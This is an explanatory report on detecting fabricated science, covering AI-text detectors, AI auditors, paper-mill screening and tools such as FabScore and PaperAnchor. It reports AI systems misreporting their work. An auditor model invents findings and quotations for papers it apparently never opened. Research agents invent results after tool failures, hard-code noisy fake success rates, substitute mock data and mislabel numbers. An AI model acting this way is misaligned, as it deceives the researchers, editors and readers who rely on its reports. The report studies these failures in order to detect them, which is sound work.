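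TAB-AUDIT also shows why a low false positive rate is hard to establish. For half of its flags to be right when the fake papers are like GPT-5.2's, the detector would have to flag fewer than one honest paper in 200 while still catching 21.8% of the fakes. The test set had 203 human papers, so even if the detector had flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could have been as high as 1.5%.

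### An auditor that made up its findings

AI auditors can wrongly flag something in a paper, but they can also report problems that do not exist and miss real ones. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three defects in each of 60 published papers: a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They then asked the free version of Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found three of six defects in two papers submitted one at a time, 18 of 30 in ten papers submitted in two batches, and four of 144 in the last 48 papers, submitted in six batches.

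The model reported no difficulty with those 48 papers. It returned neat tables with page numbers and supposed quotations, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which did not appear in any of the papers. It seems to have inferred what kind of answer the team wanted and produced it.

The researchers attribute the collapse to larger batches, but that is doubtful, because the large batches held eight papers each, only one more than a small batch in which the model had found 15 of 21 defects. The team gave the model web links instead of the text, and they acknowledge that it may have failed to open the files. If so, an editor would have received a confident report on papers the model had never opened.

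Software can catch this failure by searching the paper for each quotation and discarding any finding whose quotation is missing. This check doesn't work on general judgements, such as a claim that the results look too good, because there is nothing to search for. Such judgements also vary between models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had two AI judges assess the integrity of 30 agent-written submissions, and the second passed twice as many as the first.

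### AI error-checkers that work

AI is much better at finding honest mistakes, and it has improved quickly. Researchers often measure this with SPOT, a collection of published papers whose errors led to corrections or retractions. In 2025 no leading model found more than 21.1% of these errors, and at most 6.1% of the problems a model reported were among them.

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) retested part of the collection, 29 equation and proof errors in 26 papers on mathematics and computer science. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them. The team's own tool, which uses the same model, found 26, or 89.7%. The researchers used more lenient marking and errors that were easier to verify, so the gain since 2025 is smaller than these numbers suggest. With only 29 errors, the tool's true detection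 rate could be from about 74% to 96%.

The tool divides a paper into sections by theme and uses more computation on the difficult ones. Separate agents check each section with access to the whole paper, and another agent combines their reports and uses web search to remove invented references. This avoids giving a person too many claims to check, which is a problem with asking a model many times. If each attempt produces ten possible errors and has a 10% chance of including a serious one, a person has to check about 100 claims to find one serious error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a simpler version of the same idea, in which a second model is used to filter out the first one's false alarms.

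Some AI reviewers miss most of the errors planted in papers. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted errors that undermined a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best model they tried, identified 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 contradictions in ICLR submissions and gave the papers to two older open models. The models found 12.1%, or 22.2% when told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

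Stronger models would surely do better on Alharbi's test, since the evidence for each contradiction is in the manuscript. The evidence for an error in a proof is also in the manuscript. In a pure mathematics paper on Banach spaces, the Google tool built a counterexample to a claim on which the main theorem depended. An error-checker can also catch a fabricator who writes one number in the abstract and another in the table. But if an invented accuracy of 84.2% agrees with everything else in the paper, the checker can't tell from the manuscript whether anyone ran the experiment.

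In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether an AI auditor could detect faulty methods in work by AI research agents, such as choosing which results to report after seeing the test scores. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and did much better when it had the code and logs. Not all of these faults are fabrication, but an auditor that does little better than guessing about how a study was run is unlikely to detect whether it was run at all.

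A journal would also need to know how often an error-checker wrongly flags sound work. Jayaram and colleagues did not test their tool on papers known to be free of errors. They offered it to authors before the deadlines of two computer science conferences and surveyed 857 of them. More than 90% found the feedback helpful, but only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other said that it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can tolerate this because a false alarm takes some of their time but doesn't lead to an accusation. The same false alarm sent to an editor could start an investigation.

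### A test at realistic base rates

A better laboratory test would first separate AI authorship from fabrication. It would need AI-written papers with genuine results, which organisers could take from automated research systems after checking the files behind them, and human-written papers with invented results. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) offers a possible source for the second group. It used language models to sort 16,663 retraction notices, identified 1,540 papers retracted for fraud and collected the full text of 800 of them, along with 800 genuine papers from the same journals and years. However, its fraudulent papers include only those that somebody caught, and labels can be hard to get. *THEMIS* (2026), a test of image forensics, started with 1,432 retracted papers and could confirm a match with the kinds of fraud it studied for only 41.

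A laboratory test cannot show how detectors perform on real submissions, so a large conference or publisher would have to run the detectors on everything it receives for a year. Editors and reviewers should not see the scores, so that the scores don't affect decisions. Investigators would then request code, logs or raw data for every flagged paper. They would do the same for a random sample of the rest to estimate how many fakes the detectors missed. The investigators should not know which papers were flagged.

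Suppose 200 of 10,000 submissions are fabricated. If TAB-AUDIT performed as it did on GPT-5.2's papers, it would flag about 573 papers, 44 of them fake. A random 500 of the unflagged papers would contain about eight more fakes. If it performed as it did on GPT-4o's papers, the 500 would probably contain one or none. Eight is too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, and the true figure could be between about 13% and 40%. But it is enough to tell a detector that works from one that misses most fakes. The trial would need a little over 1,000 requests for data.

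The trial could also show whether a weak detector is worth using. If investigators can examine only 573 papers, they would find about 11 fakes by picking at random and 44 by following TAB-AUDIT's flags, even with its poor performance on the newer model. Following o3's labels would less than double the number of fakes found per paper examined, compared with random selection. If a detector's advantage over random selection disappeared on real submissions, a journal would do better to choose papers for data checks by lottery, which costs nothing and doesn't single out anyone's writing style.

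## Screening for paper mills

A detector that examines only the manuscript relies on its wording and numbers. Paper mills also leave evidence elsewhere because they are businesses that have to advertise, fill author lists with paying customers and get the papers published. Researchers have learned to look for traces of each step.

### What mills sell

For *BuyTheBy*, Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven mills in seven countries, most of them for places on author lists. First authorship cost between $57 and $5,631, with a median of $788, and fifth place cost about half as much. An Indian mill also sold textbook authorships, "national" awards and patents. Patents help academics in India win promotion, as Richardson explains in Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot can cost you*. Mills also sell citations and help with visa applications, according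 to the researcher Yagmur Ozturk, interviewed in Berroir's *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »* (2026).

Mills probably write so many manuscripts by reusing templates, with ready-made sentences in which only the gene or the disease changes. Scancar and colleagues add that a mill may send one manuscript to several journals at once and wait for the first acceptance. Some mills also pay for acceptance. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation in which an editor was offered $3,000 for each of a mill's papers they accepted.

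*Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles* (Cheng, Yang and Allen, 2026) reports that journals had retracted 10,409 mill papers by 2024, with a sharp peak in 2023. Adam Day, founder of the detection company Clear Skies, has estimated that mills produced about 400,000 papers (cited in Abalkina, 2024). If that is roughly right, journals have retracted about one in 40.

### Odd phrases and wrong reagents

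The best-known textual sign is the tortured phrase, an awkward synonym for a standard term. Some authors copy a published text and run it through software that swaps words, so that plagiarism checkers won't detect the copying. The software also replaces fixed terms, so "breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril" and "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness", two examples from Retraction Watch's *Plague of anomalies in conference proceedings hint at systemic issues* (2023). A specialist would be unlikely to write either by accident. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that the physics publisher IOP Publishing has retracted nearly 100 conference papers that contained such phrases. One of them used "savvy lattices" for "smart grids".

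In molecular biology, investigators can also check reagents, the materials used in an experiment. To switch off a gene, researchers use a short nucleotide sequence that matches it, and they print the sequence in the paper, so anyone can look it up in a genetic database. If it matches a different gene, the experiment could not have worked as described, although an honest author may have copied the wrong sequence. Other papers name cell lines that nobody can trace. Journals seldom act on problems in this field. Investigators writing for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, had identified 712 problematic genetics papers, and 97% remained uncorrected.

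### The screen that flagged 261,245 cancer papers

Scancar and colleagues looked for templates across all of cancer research. They took 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products and an equal number presumed genuine. They trained BERT, an early language model that can learn to classify texts, on most of these papers. The program uses only the title and abstract, scores each sentence for its resemblance to the retracted papers, and averages the scores. The team set the threshold for flagging a paper to keep false alarms low.

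Among papers held back from training, the program caught 239 of 276 mill papers (87%) and wrongly flagged 12 of 275 genuine ones (4.4%). It also caught 87% of a separate collection of suspected mill papers compiled by image investigators, and wrongly flagged 27 of 3,100 genuine papers (0.9%). It flagged 72% of 873 papers that other researchers had listed for wrong sequences or untraceable cell lines, although it had no information about those errors.

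The team then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.9%. The share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022.

The number of these papers that came from mills depends on the program's false positive rate on ordinary cancer papers, which nobody has measured. If *q* is the share of papers flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the share that truly resembles mill output is (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). This share is about 7% with the error rates from the first test and about 10% with those from the second. But if the program wrongly flagged 9% of ordinary honest papers, the true share would be about 1%.

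A rate as high as 9% is conceivable, because the presumed genuine papers were not typical. To avoid including undetected fakes, the team chose papers from Scandinavian institutions, highly cited Taiwanese papers and papers from four elite journals. Only 101 came from Chinese institutions, and all 101 had appeared in the elite journals. Routine papers from Chinese hospitals may share more wording with mill papers than the presumed genuine papers do, and the program flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers.

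The mill papers that the program missed are weak evidence that it is not biased against Chinese writing. Scancar and colleagues read them as a sign of this because authors in China wrote 90% of them, compared with 47% of all the papers in the validation sets. But half of the validation papers were controls, very few of them Chinese, so about nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese. A program that missed mill papers at the same rate for every country would have produced the same 90%. Running it on a few hundred ordinary Chinese papers whose raw data somebody has checked would settle the question.

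### Strangers as co-authors

A mill that sells authorship of one paper to six strangers creates an unlikely team. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, argue that mills have to fabricate these collaborations as well as the text, and that the collaborations are a better place to look for signs of a mill. They note that most mill submissions come from people who have never submitted to the journal before or have never published at all. Many honest newcomers also fit that description, so it can only raise suspicion.

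Other traces come from the submission process. The mill known as Tanu.pro creates a new email address for each submission, often with a country domain that doesn't match the author's institution. Abalkina and Kleiner identified more than 60 suspicious domains this way in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*. Author names that change after submission may mean that someone sold places on the paper late. *Science of the Total Environment*, an Elsevier journal, retracted 165 papers in roughly the first nine months of 2026, most of them for "suspicious" authorship changes or editors' conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026).

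### Titles offered for sale

The most direct evidence that a paper came from a mill is the mill's advertisement for it. In *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), Anna Abalkina, a social scientist at the Free University of Berlin, searched for papers with the same or nearly the same titles as 1,009 offers from a Russian mill and found 434.

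Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, applied the method to conferences of IEEE, the engineering society. They gathered more than 4,000 offers from over 200 social media channels, matched them to published papers with partly automated methods, and had people assess the matches. The first version, in April 2026, listed 1,720 papers in 286 proceedings, and these made up 23.51% of the papers at the worst-affected conference. The updated version matched 2,062 papers in 366 proceedings to 4,407 advertised titles.

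IEEE conferences published 47% of the advertised titles, a rare measure of how checks perform on real submissions. Some of the other papers may never have reached IEEE, and others may have appeared under altered titles, so the conferences' checks stopped at most 53% of the advertised papers. Local organisations run many of these conferences, and IEEE usually examines their peer review only when a problem comes up, according to *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* (李, 2026), a report in the newspaper China Science Daily. At some of the conferences, up to 73% of papers had exactly six authors. Abalkina suspects that the way IEEE's website displays author lists makes a seventh place hard to sell.

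By August, IEEE had retracted only 66 of the 2,062 papers. In late October it retracted 1,417 more of them at once, which brought the total to 1,622, or 79%. Specialists described this as the largest single batch of retractions by any academic publisher, according to 王 (2026), in *创纪录的撤稿*. By contrast, more than ten years after Elisabeth Bik published her findings on papers with duplicated images, journals had acted on about 60% of those papers. Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review* (2026) reports that IEEE used new screening methods for its own review of the papers. Publishers may find an advertisement easier to act on than a statistical anomaly because it takes no expertise to understand.

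### Who cites the suspect papers

Mills have a reason to cite their own earlier papers, because citations are part of what they sell. Adrian Barnett and colleagues, who had helped to build the cancer screen, ran it on 33,159 papers that 20 high-impact journals in molecular oncology published from 2012 to 2023. It flagged 4,085 (12.3%), with at least one in every journal except *Nature Cancer*. The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest, with the largest gap in the first years after publication, and they tended to cite each other. In two journals they accounted for 57% of citations. The team calculated that suspect papers raised one journal's two-year citation rate by 10% to 21% a year. These figures come from 许 (2026), *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大*, which covered the team's preprint in July.

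Day objected that the screen is known to flag genuine papers. Barnett replied that some of the 4,085 papers may well be genuine, but that the sample is large enough for the overall pattern to hold. He is right if the false flags are random, since they would then shrink the gap between the two groups. But the screen may react to the vocabulary of a fashionable topic, such as microRNAs. It would then flag genuine papers that cite each other and are highly cited because many researchers work on the topic.

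The suspect papers had high citation counts but low readership, according to Rediff's October 2026 report, *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills*. This counts against the innocent explanation that they were cited often because their topics were fashionable, since papers on fashionable topics should also have readers. Comparing flagged papers with unflagged ones on the same topic, in the same journal and year, would better show whether fashion or manipulation explains the citations.

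### The publishers' shared tools

If a paper mill sends each journal only one paper, no editor can see a pattern. The STM Integrity Hub screens manuscripts from many publishers, so it can detect when the same manuscript is under review in two places. *The Research Integrity Hub* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2024) describes this check and one of the Hub's first applications, the Paper Mill Checker Tool, to which integrity staff upload selected manuscripts. Publishers can also turn on tools from outside companies.

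| | May 2024 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts screened a month | over 20,000 | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Publishers using it in their workflow | not given | over 35 | over 50 |
| Independent tools | not given | 15 | 20 |
| Suspected mill submissions intercepted a month | not given | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

Oddly, the number of interceptions (last row) stayed the same between STM's figures for September 2025 and those for June 2026, although screening grew by 60% and the number of tools by a third. The share intercepted therefore fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. If 2% of submissions come from mills, an estimate Porter and McIntosh use, about 4,000 of the 200,000 manuscripts would be mill products, and the Hub would be helping to stop a quarter of them.

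The fall could mean that the publishers that joined recently attract fewer mills, that mills have learned to avoid journals that use the Hub, or that the newer fakes are getting through. It is also possible that nobody has updated the number, since AIP Publishing, a member, describes it as an estimate by the participating publishers. STM could clear this up by publishing how many manuscripts each tool flags and how many of those flags a person later confirms.

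### Are the textual signs fading?

A language model can paraphrase a stolen article without producing garbled phrases such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer", and it can write a new abstract for every customer. The signs that depend on wording should therefore become rarer, but there is little direct evidence for this.

In the cancer literature, the number of flagged papers rose exponentially until 2022, then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues offer three explanations: journals acted against the mills, mills moved to new templates after generative AI arrived, or PubMed, the database they searched, had not yet listed all the recent papers. The fall may also reflect their training data, which came from papers that journals had already retracted. Retraction takes almost three years on average, so a screen trained on retracted papers is fitted to how mills used to write.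 Tortured phrases persisted after chatbots arrived. At one engineering conference in Ethiopia in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, 260 of the 324 papers contained nonsensical text.

The commercial signs of a paper mill look more durable, because a mill that uses a language model to write its papers still has to advertise authorship places to strangers. The Russian mill in Richardson and colleagues' dataset listed 85 topics on its newer website in April 2024 and 491 in April 2026.

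Mills adapt, however. They change titles between the advertisement and the published version, and place papers in a different journal from the one they promised. Four of the seven mills never name the journal, and the Indian one switched off the export function on its Telegram channel after researchers used it. A mill could also sell only through private messages, although that would make it harder to find customers.

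Language models may also shrink the market for paper mills. A student who can get a passable manuscript from a chatbot has less reason to pay $788 for one. Screening for mills would miss fabricators who work alone, because they don't advertise, recruit strangers or trade citations. Mills could still sell access to a friendly editor and a supply of citations, so the ones that survive may depend more on corrupt editors and less on writing.

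The IEEE list would allow a proper test of text screening, because Abalkina and colleagues found those papers through advertisements, not through their wording. Researchers could run a tortured-phrase search and a template detector on all 2,062 papers, and on other papers from the same conferences, and compare the results for each year from 2021 to 2026. If the tools flagged a shrinking share of the advertised papers while their false positive rate held steady, the textual signs would be fading. The list averages about 340 papers a year, which is enough to measure the share to within roughly five percentage points. The test might overstate how well the tools work, because a mill that advertises in public may also be careless about its prose.

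Reagent errors could be used in the same way for cancer papers. The screen flagged 72% of the earlier papers that had such errors, so a much lower rate among papers from 2025 and 2026 with these errors would suggest that mills have changed their templates.

### A sold paper and a false result

Mill screening is looking for a trade in authorship, and most of its evidence does not touch the results.

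| Sign | What it shows | How an honest paper could have it | Can a language model remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortured phrases | Somebody disguised or badly reworded a text | An author with weak English used a rewriting tool | Yes |
| Template wording | The text resembles known mill papers | A mill copied the honest paper | Yes |
| Wrong sequence or cell line | The experiment could not have worked as printed | A copying error | Perhaps, by checking a database |
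| Reused image | At least one caption is wrong | Mixed-up files | Yes, by making a new image |
| Unlikely co-authors | The authors have no visible history together | A new collaboration | No |
| Title offered for sale | Somebody offered places on a paper with that title | A mill copied the title of a genuine manuscript | Only by changing the title |
| Circular citations | The papers support each other's citation counts | A small field | No |

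Only the wrong reagents and the reused images are evidence about whether an experiment took place. IEEE wrote in its retraction notices that the papers may have been sold, which is a claim about authorship. A mill could in principle sell places on a paper whose simulations really ran. Readers still should not rely on any of these papers, because nobody can say who did the work or answer questions about it. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite papers linked to one suspected mill, based on an analysis of nearly 2,000 of them.

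Suspicious features are weakest as evidence of a false result in the mass-produced papers that worry Barnett and Spick. These papers test one pair of variables from an open health dataset, such as the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The NHANES records are real, so data forensics will find nothing wrong.

The problem with these papers is the number of associations tested. If researchers test 1,000 pairs of unrelated variables, about 50 will pass the usual .05 threshold by chance, and those are the ones that become papers. Mills can produce such papers easily, but so can honest researchers in a hurry, so the formula is a poor sign of a mill. Unlike with laboratory work, a journal's reviewer can download the same data and check whether the association survives a correction for multiple tests or a different choice of survey years.

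### Accusing the wrong author

Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of submissions come from mills, about 30% of the papers flagged by the cancer screen would be honest. If the share is 2%, as Porter and McIntosh estimate for journals as a whole, 33% to 71% of flags would be wrong, depending on which of the two measured false positive rates applies. The risk of a false flag could be higher for an author from a country whose papers the screen flags heavily.

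Mills can also plant false evidence. When the Russian mill noticed that researchers were watching its website, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles based on articles that other people had already published. Richardson and colleagues recognised the fakes because their price was zero and the purchase button did not work. An investigator who only matched titles could have accused thousands of genuine authors. The matches in the IEEE study are stronger evidence because the advertisements came before the papers. Even a sound match does not show which of the six authors paid. IEEE's head of publication ethics, Luigi Longobardi, has asked universities and funders to join the investigation into authorship, since a publisher cannot easily find out who bought a place on a paper.

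Requiring a second, different kind of evidence makes flags much more reliable. In the worse case at 2%, only 29% of text flags are correct. If half of mill papers but only 5% of honest ones have an implausible author list, about 80% of papers with both signs come from mills. This assumes the two signs are independent for honest authors, but a hospital doctor who writes from a borrowed template and lists colleagues from several departments might innocently show both.

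Three journals from one large publisher already use the cancer screen on submissions. A person makes every decision, with several tools to consult, and the journals reject a flagged manuscript only after finding a serious integrity problem by other means. They do not tell authors about the flag, so that mills cannot learn which templates to drop. Scancar and colleagues have not released their program for the same reason. Because of this secrecy, honest authors may wait longer for a decision without knowing why and have no chance to explain. Outsiders also cannot test the program on the ordinary papers that its validation left out. The team could reduce that problem by giving the program to a few independent researchers who agree not to share it.

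## Invented results in papers written by AI research agents

Unlike a paper mill, an AI research agent may fabricate a result for a user who wanted a real one. But it usually leaves code, logs and result files, so anyone who has them can check the paper against what the agent did. This is rarely possible for papers from hospitals or laboratories.

### Filling a gap

Agents often invent a result after something goes wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents whose tools stopped working stated a value they did not have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply identified the failure. Agents that received a clear error reported it honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named failure as a possible outcome cut dishonest answers about tenfold.

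The developers of the Earth-science agents that passed off random numbers as model output made a similar fix. Some of their agents had also invented lookup tables and cited real datasets as the source. *From FAIR to AWARE* reports that the developers now ban such substitutes. A tool that cannot reach its source must return an error that names what is missing, and a program scans the agents' code and stops any run that fills model output from a random-number generator.

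Some invented results come from failed tools, which are easy to fix. But agents also take shortcuts when an experiment is too complicated for them to program, and those shortcuts produce no error message.

### How FabScore checks a paper

FabScore, the system that Chen and colleagues built, looks for these shortcuts by giving a paper and its code to a coding agent, which works in four steps:

1. It lists the paper's claims, meaning every number in the results tables and text, and every figure. It skips settings such as the number of training rounds.
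2. It reads the code, data files and saved logs, and looks for conflicts with the paper. This settles some claims.
3. It runs the code for claims that reading could not settle.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

The agent labels a claim "verified" if the code, the logs or a new run supports it, "no code files" if it finds nothing that could have produced the number, and "insufficient evidence" if it finds something but not enough to decide.

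The other three verdicts are types of fabrication. "Data fabrication" means the code uses different data from those in the paper, such as mock data in place of a real dataset. "Experiment fabrication" means the code carries out a different procedure. "Result fabrication" means the procedure matches but the printed number does not. A claim with several faults gets the first verdict that applies, in the order listed here.

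One conference paper reported that its method had a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal within a set number of steps. But the evaluation script never counted any attempts. It added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85, which also produced a believable margin of error. Rerunning the script would give a number close to 85.5%, so a check that only compared outputs would have missed the fabrication, which was visible in the code.

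### What it found in 144 papers

Chen and colleagues used FabScore to extract 6,978 claims from 144 AI-generated papers that came with code. It verified half of the claims, left 28.8% unresolved, and classified 21.2% as fabricated. Experiment fabrication accounted for 16.8% of all claims, result fabrication for 3.0%, and data fabrication for 1.4%.

Hard-coded or simulated values accounted for 44.6% of the experiment fabrications. Another 27.5% came from incorrectly programmed formulas and other bugs. These bugs make up about a fifth of everything FabScore counted as fabrication, though a human programmer could make the same mistakes.

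The papers FabScore checked included 54 submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with an AI system as the main author and some human involvement. FabScore found at least one fabrication in 38 of them (70.4%), including 16 of the 27 accepted papers (59.3%). The conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims, mostly because they judged the text, not the code.

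Six AI researchers checked the fabrications that FabScore reported in 30 papers, with two assessing each one. They confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. They did not look for fabrications that FabScore had missed, so its sensitivity is unknown.

The study does give some evidence of how many fabrications FabScore missed. The 98.6% applies to FabScore with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team also tried OpenAI's Codex on the same 30 papers. Codex reported 337 fabrications, of which the researchers confirmed 270, a precision of 80.1%. Chen and colleagues preferred Claude Code because it made fewer false accusations. But if there were at least 270 genuine cases, the 142 that Claude Code found were at most 53% of them. That figure is approximate because the two agents may have split some claims differently, but the overall rate of 21.2% is probably too low.

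### Are the rates falling?

The papers came from three automated systems and the conference. The last column leaves out claims that FabScore could not settle.

| Source | Year | Papers | Papers with a fabrication | Claims fabricated | Claims not settled | Fabricated, as a share of settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 2024 | 30 | 43.3% | 13.9% | 3.6% | 14% |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 30 | 50.0% | 50.9% | 7.4% | 55% |
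| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 27 | 59.3% | 11.7% | 68.5% | 37% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 27 | 81.5% | 53.6% | 16.5% | 64% |
| FARS | 2026 | 30 | 10.0% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

When all claims are counted, the accepted conference papers appear to have a much lower rate of fabrication than the rejected ones. But FabScore could not settle two-thirds of the accepted papers' claims, so the difference may exist partly because those papers gave it less material to check.

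FARS, the newest system, did far better than the others, but the table does not show a steady decline, because the 2025 papers were worse than those from 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI Scientist did relatively well because its developers gave it fixed datasets and working code to modify. FARS also had advantages that gave it fewer reasons to make something up, regardless of how honest its models are. Its developers stored common datasets and models in advance, gave it 160 graphics processors, let it publish negative results and had it check each number against its source files while writing.

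Three papers out of 30 is also a small number, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. People who checked FARS papers against the code, logs and raw output found more problems. *FARS* reports integrity violations in 39 of 140 papers (27.9%), under a broader definition than FabScore's that included invented citations, for example. They recorded fabricated results in 16 reviews and invented methods or baselines in 20. If each of those reviews concerned a different paper, 26% of the papers had a problem of the sort that FabScore covers.

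Tests on newer agents offer some evidence that invented results are becoming less common. The benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave each of nine agents 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and had an AI judge compare each resulting paper with its files. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed 11 times out of 15 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol six times. Claude Opus 5.5 passed four times, and the other three Anthropic models never did.

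The judge was GPT-6 Astra, so it was rating its own papers. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rate a sample of 30 papers, it also rated OpenAI's agents the cleanest. They found that the papers failed only 1% of the original judge's tests for hard-coded values, but 52% of the tests that compared the paper's description with the code. Typically a paper claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine, or 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Blatant substitution therefore seems rarer among the newest agents, while careless reporting is still common. The benchmark and FabScore used different tasks and standards, so comparing them does not show how much rarer.

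An agent can also catch results that another agent invented. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the code and every raw model exchange behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. In five cases, a subagent had invented or misreported a result, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five before the final draft. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents invent results or catch them.

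### Real numbers in the wrong place

When AI agents report results carelessly, they often present a real number as a measurement of the wrong thing. In the sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, the agents' files supported 158 of 211 results. Another 47 numbers appeared in the files but measured something else, and six were missing. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57 that came from a line recording how many seconds a step had taken. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score belonged to the method it was supposed to beat.

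Searching the files for the printed number is therefore a poor test. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because a large set of result files contains almost any value. The tracing program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also compares the words around the number with the label of the file entry. If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words in the label, the score is

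|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|).

Suppose eight words surround the number, the label has four words, and three words appear in both. The score is 3/√(9 × 8), or about 0.35, well above the pass mark of 0.12. The program then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. To guard against chance matches, it certifies the original only if none of the ten scores as high.

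Annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. The program certifies only about a quarter of a paper's results, so it is better at confirming numbers than at finding bad ones.

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) prevents such mistakes while the agent is writing. For every number it types, the agent writes a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the value from the raw files. After each edit, a program reruns the recipes and reports any mismatches to the agent. Each recipe must read data that existed before the writing began and may not contain the printed number.

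To test the system, the researchers planted 138 errors in 24 drafts, up to six in each, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise the drafts. Without a check, an average of 3.1 errors per draft remained. When the prompt only offered the check as a tool, 3.0 remained. When the check ran automatically, none did. Even when a note from the "lead author" told the agent not to weaken the headline results, it corrected every error that flattered the paper's method.

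The agents also made errors of their own. In a random sample of 300 numbers that they had added or changed, about 4% were wrong. Two people recomputed 122 of the 300 by hand and found 16 errors. PaperAnchor's check caught 14 of them but also flagged 27 correct numbers. In the two cases it missed, the recipe calculated something close to, but not the same as, what the sentence described, such as a count of 14 data series where the sentence referred to 12 distinct ones.

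PaperAnchor protects only the writing stage. If the script with the fixed success rate of 0.85 had saved its output to a results file, a recipe could have read that file and confirmed the number. In FabScore's data, only 14% of the fabrications were cases where the experiment was otherwise sound but the printed number didn't match it.

### What running the code can't settle

Rerunning an experiment requires the code and often more. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), an August survey, examined what the developers of 24 research systems had released and found code for 20 of them (83%), but random seeds or execution traces for only nine (38%). A seed is the starting value for a program's random choices, and rerunning an experiment without it usually gives a slightly different number, so the checker has to decide how large a difference is normal. A trace records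 what the system did, and without one it is hard to tell whether a result was typical or the best of 50 attempts. The survey did not test whether the released code runs, so outsiders could rerun at most 83% of these systems.

The computing cost of rerunning experiments is another obstacle. Producing 166 papers with FARS cost about $186,000, or $1,120 each, including the cost of thinking up and writing the papers. If rerunning the experiments cost half as much per paper, a publisher would pay $5.6 million to check 10,000 such submissions, or $364,000 to check only the 650 flagged in the earlier worked example.

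A successful rerun shows that the code produces the reported number, but not that the number is meaningful. In one case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, an agent simulated 400 farmers to compare private buyers with cooperatives. It set payment reliability at 0.72 for private buyers and 0.9 for cooperatives, and the simulation then found that cooperatives served farmers better. The code was clear, the statistics were careful, and the agent admitted that it had chosen the values. Nothing was fabricated, and a rerun would confirm every figure, yet the paper contains no evidence about real farmers. Rerunning the code also can't show whether an input file came from a real experiment.

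If a paper comes without code, a checker can try to rebuild the experiment from its description. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this for 93 published studies in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. The agents had between 4 and 72 hours, depending on the study, to write a program that regenerated the evidence from scratch. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 studies (14%). For 71 studies, none of the ten agents achieved a full reproduction.

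These failures are weak evidence against the original studies, because an expert had already reproduced the chosen result for each task. A journal that took the best agent's failure as a sign of fabrication would have flagged 80 of the 93. Even partial success varied widely by field, with an average score of 84% in computational materials science and 34% for one type of radio-frequency component. Agents may soon be good enough to check papers this way in some fields, but for now only a successful reproduction is informative.

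### How to tell whether the problem is fading

FARS has better models and equipment than older systems, but it also has different tasks and built-in checks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the model. To do that, researchers could change only the model and keep the tasks, tools and computing budget the same. Some tasks should contain an obstacle, such as a dataset that no longer exists or a measurement that would take too long. The researchers could then count how often each model reports the obstacle and how often it invents a result.

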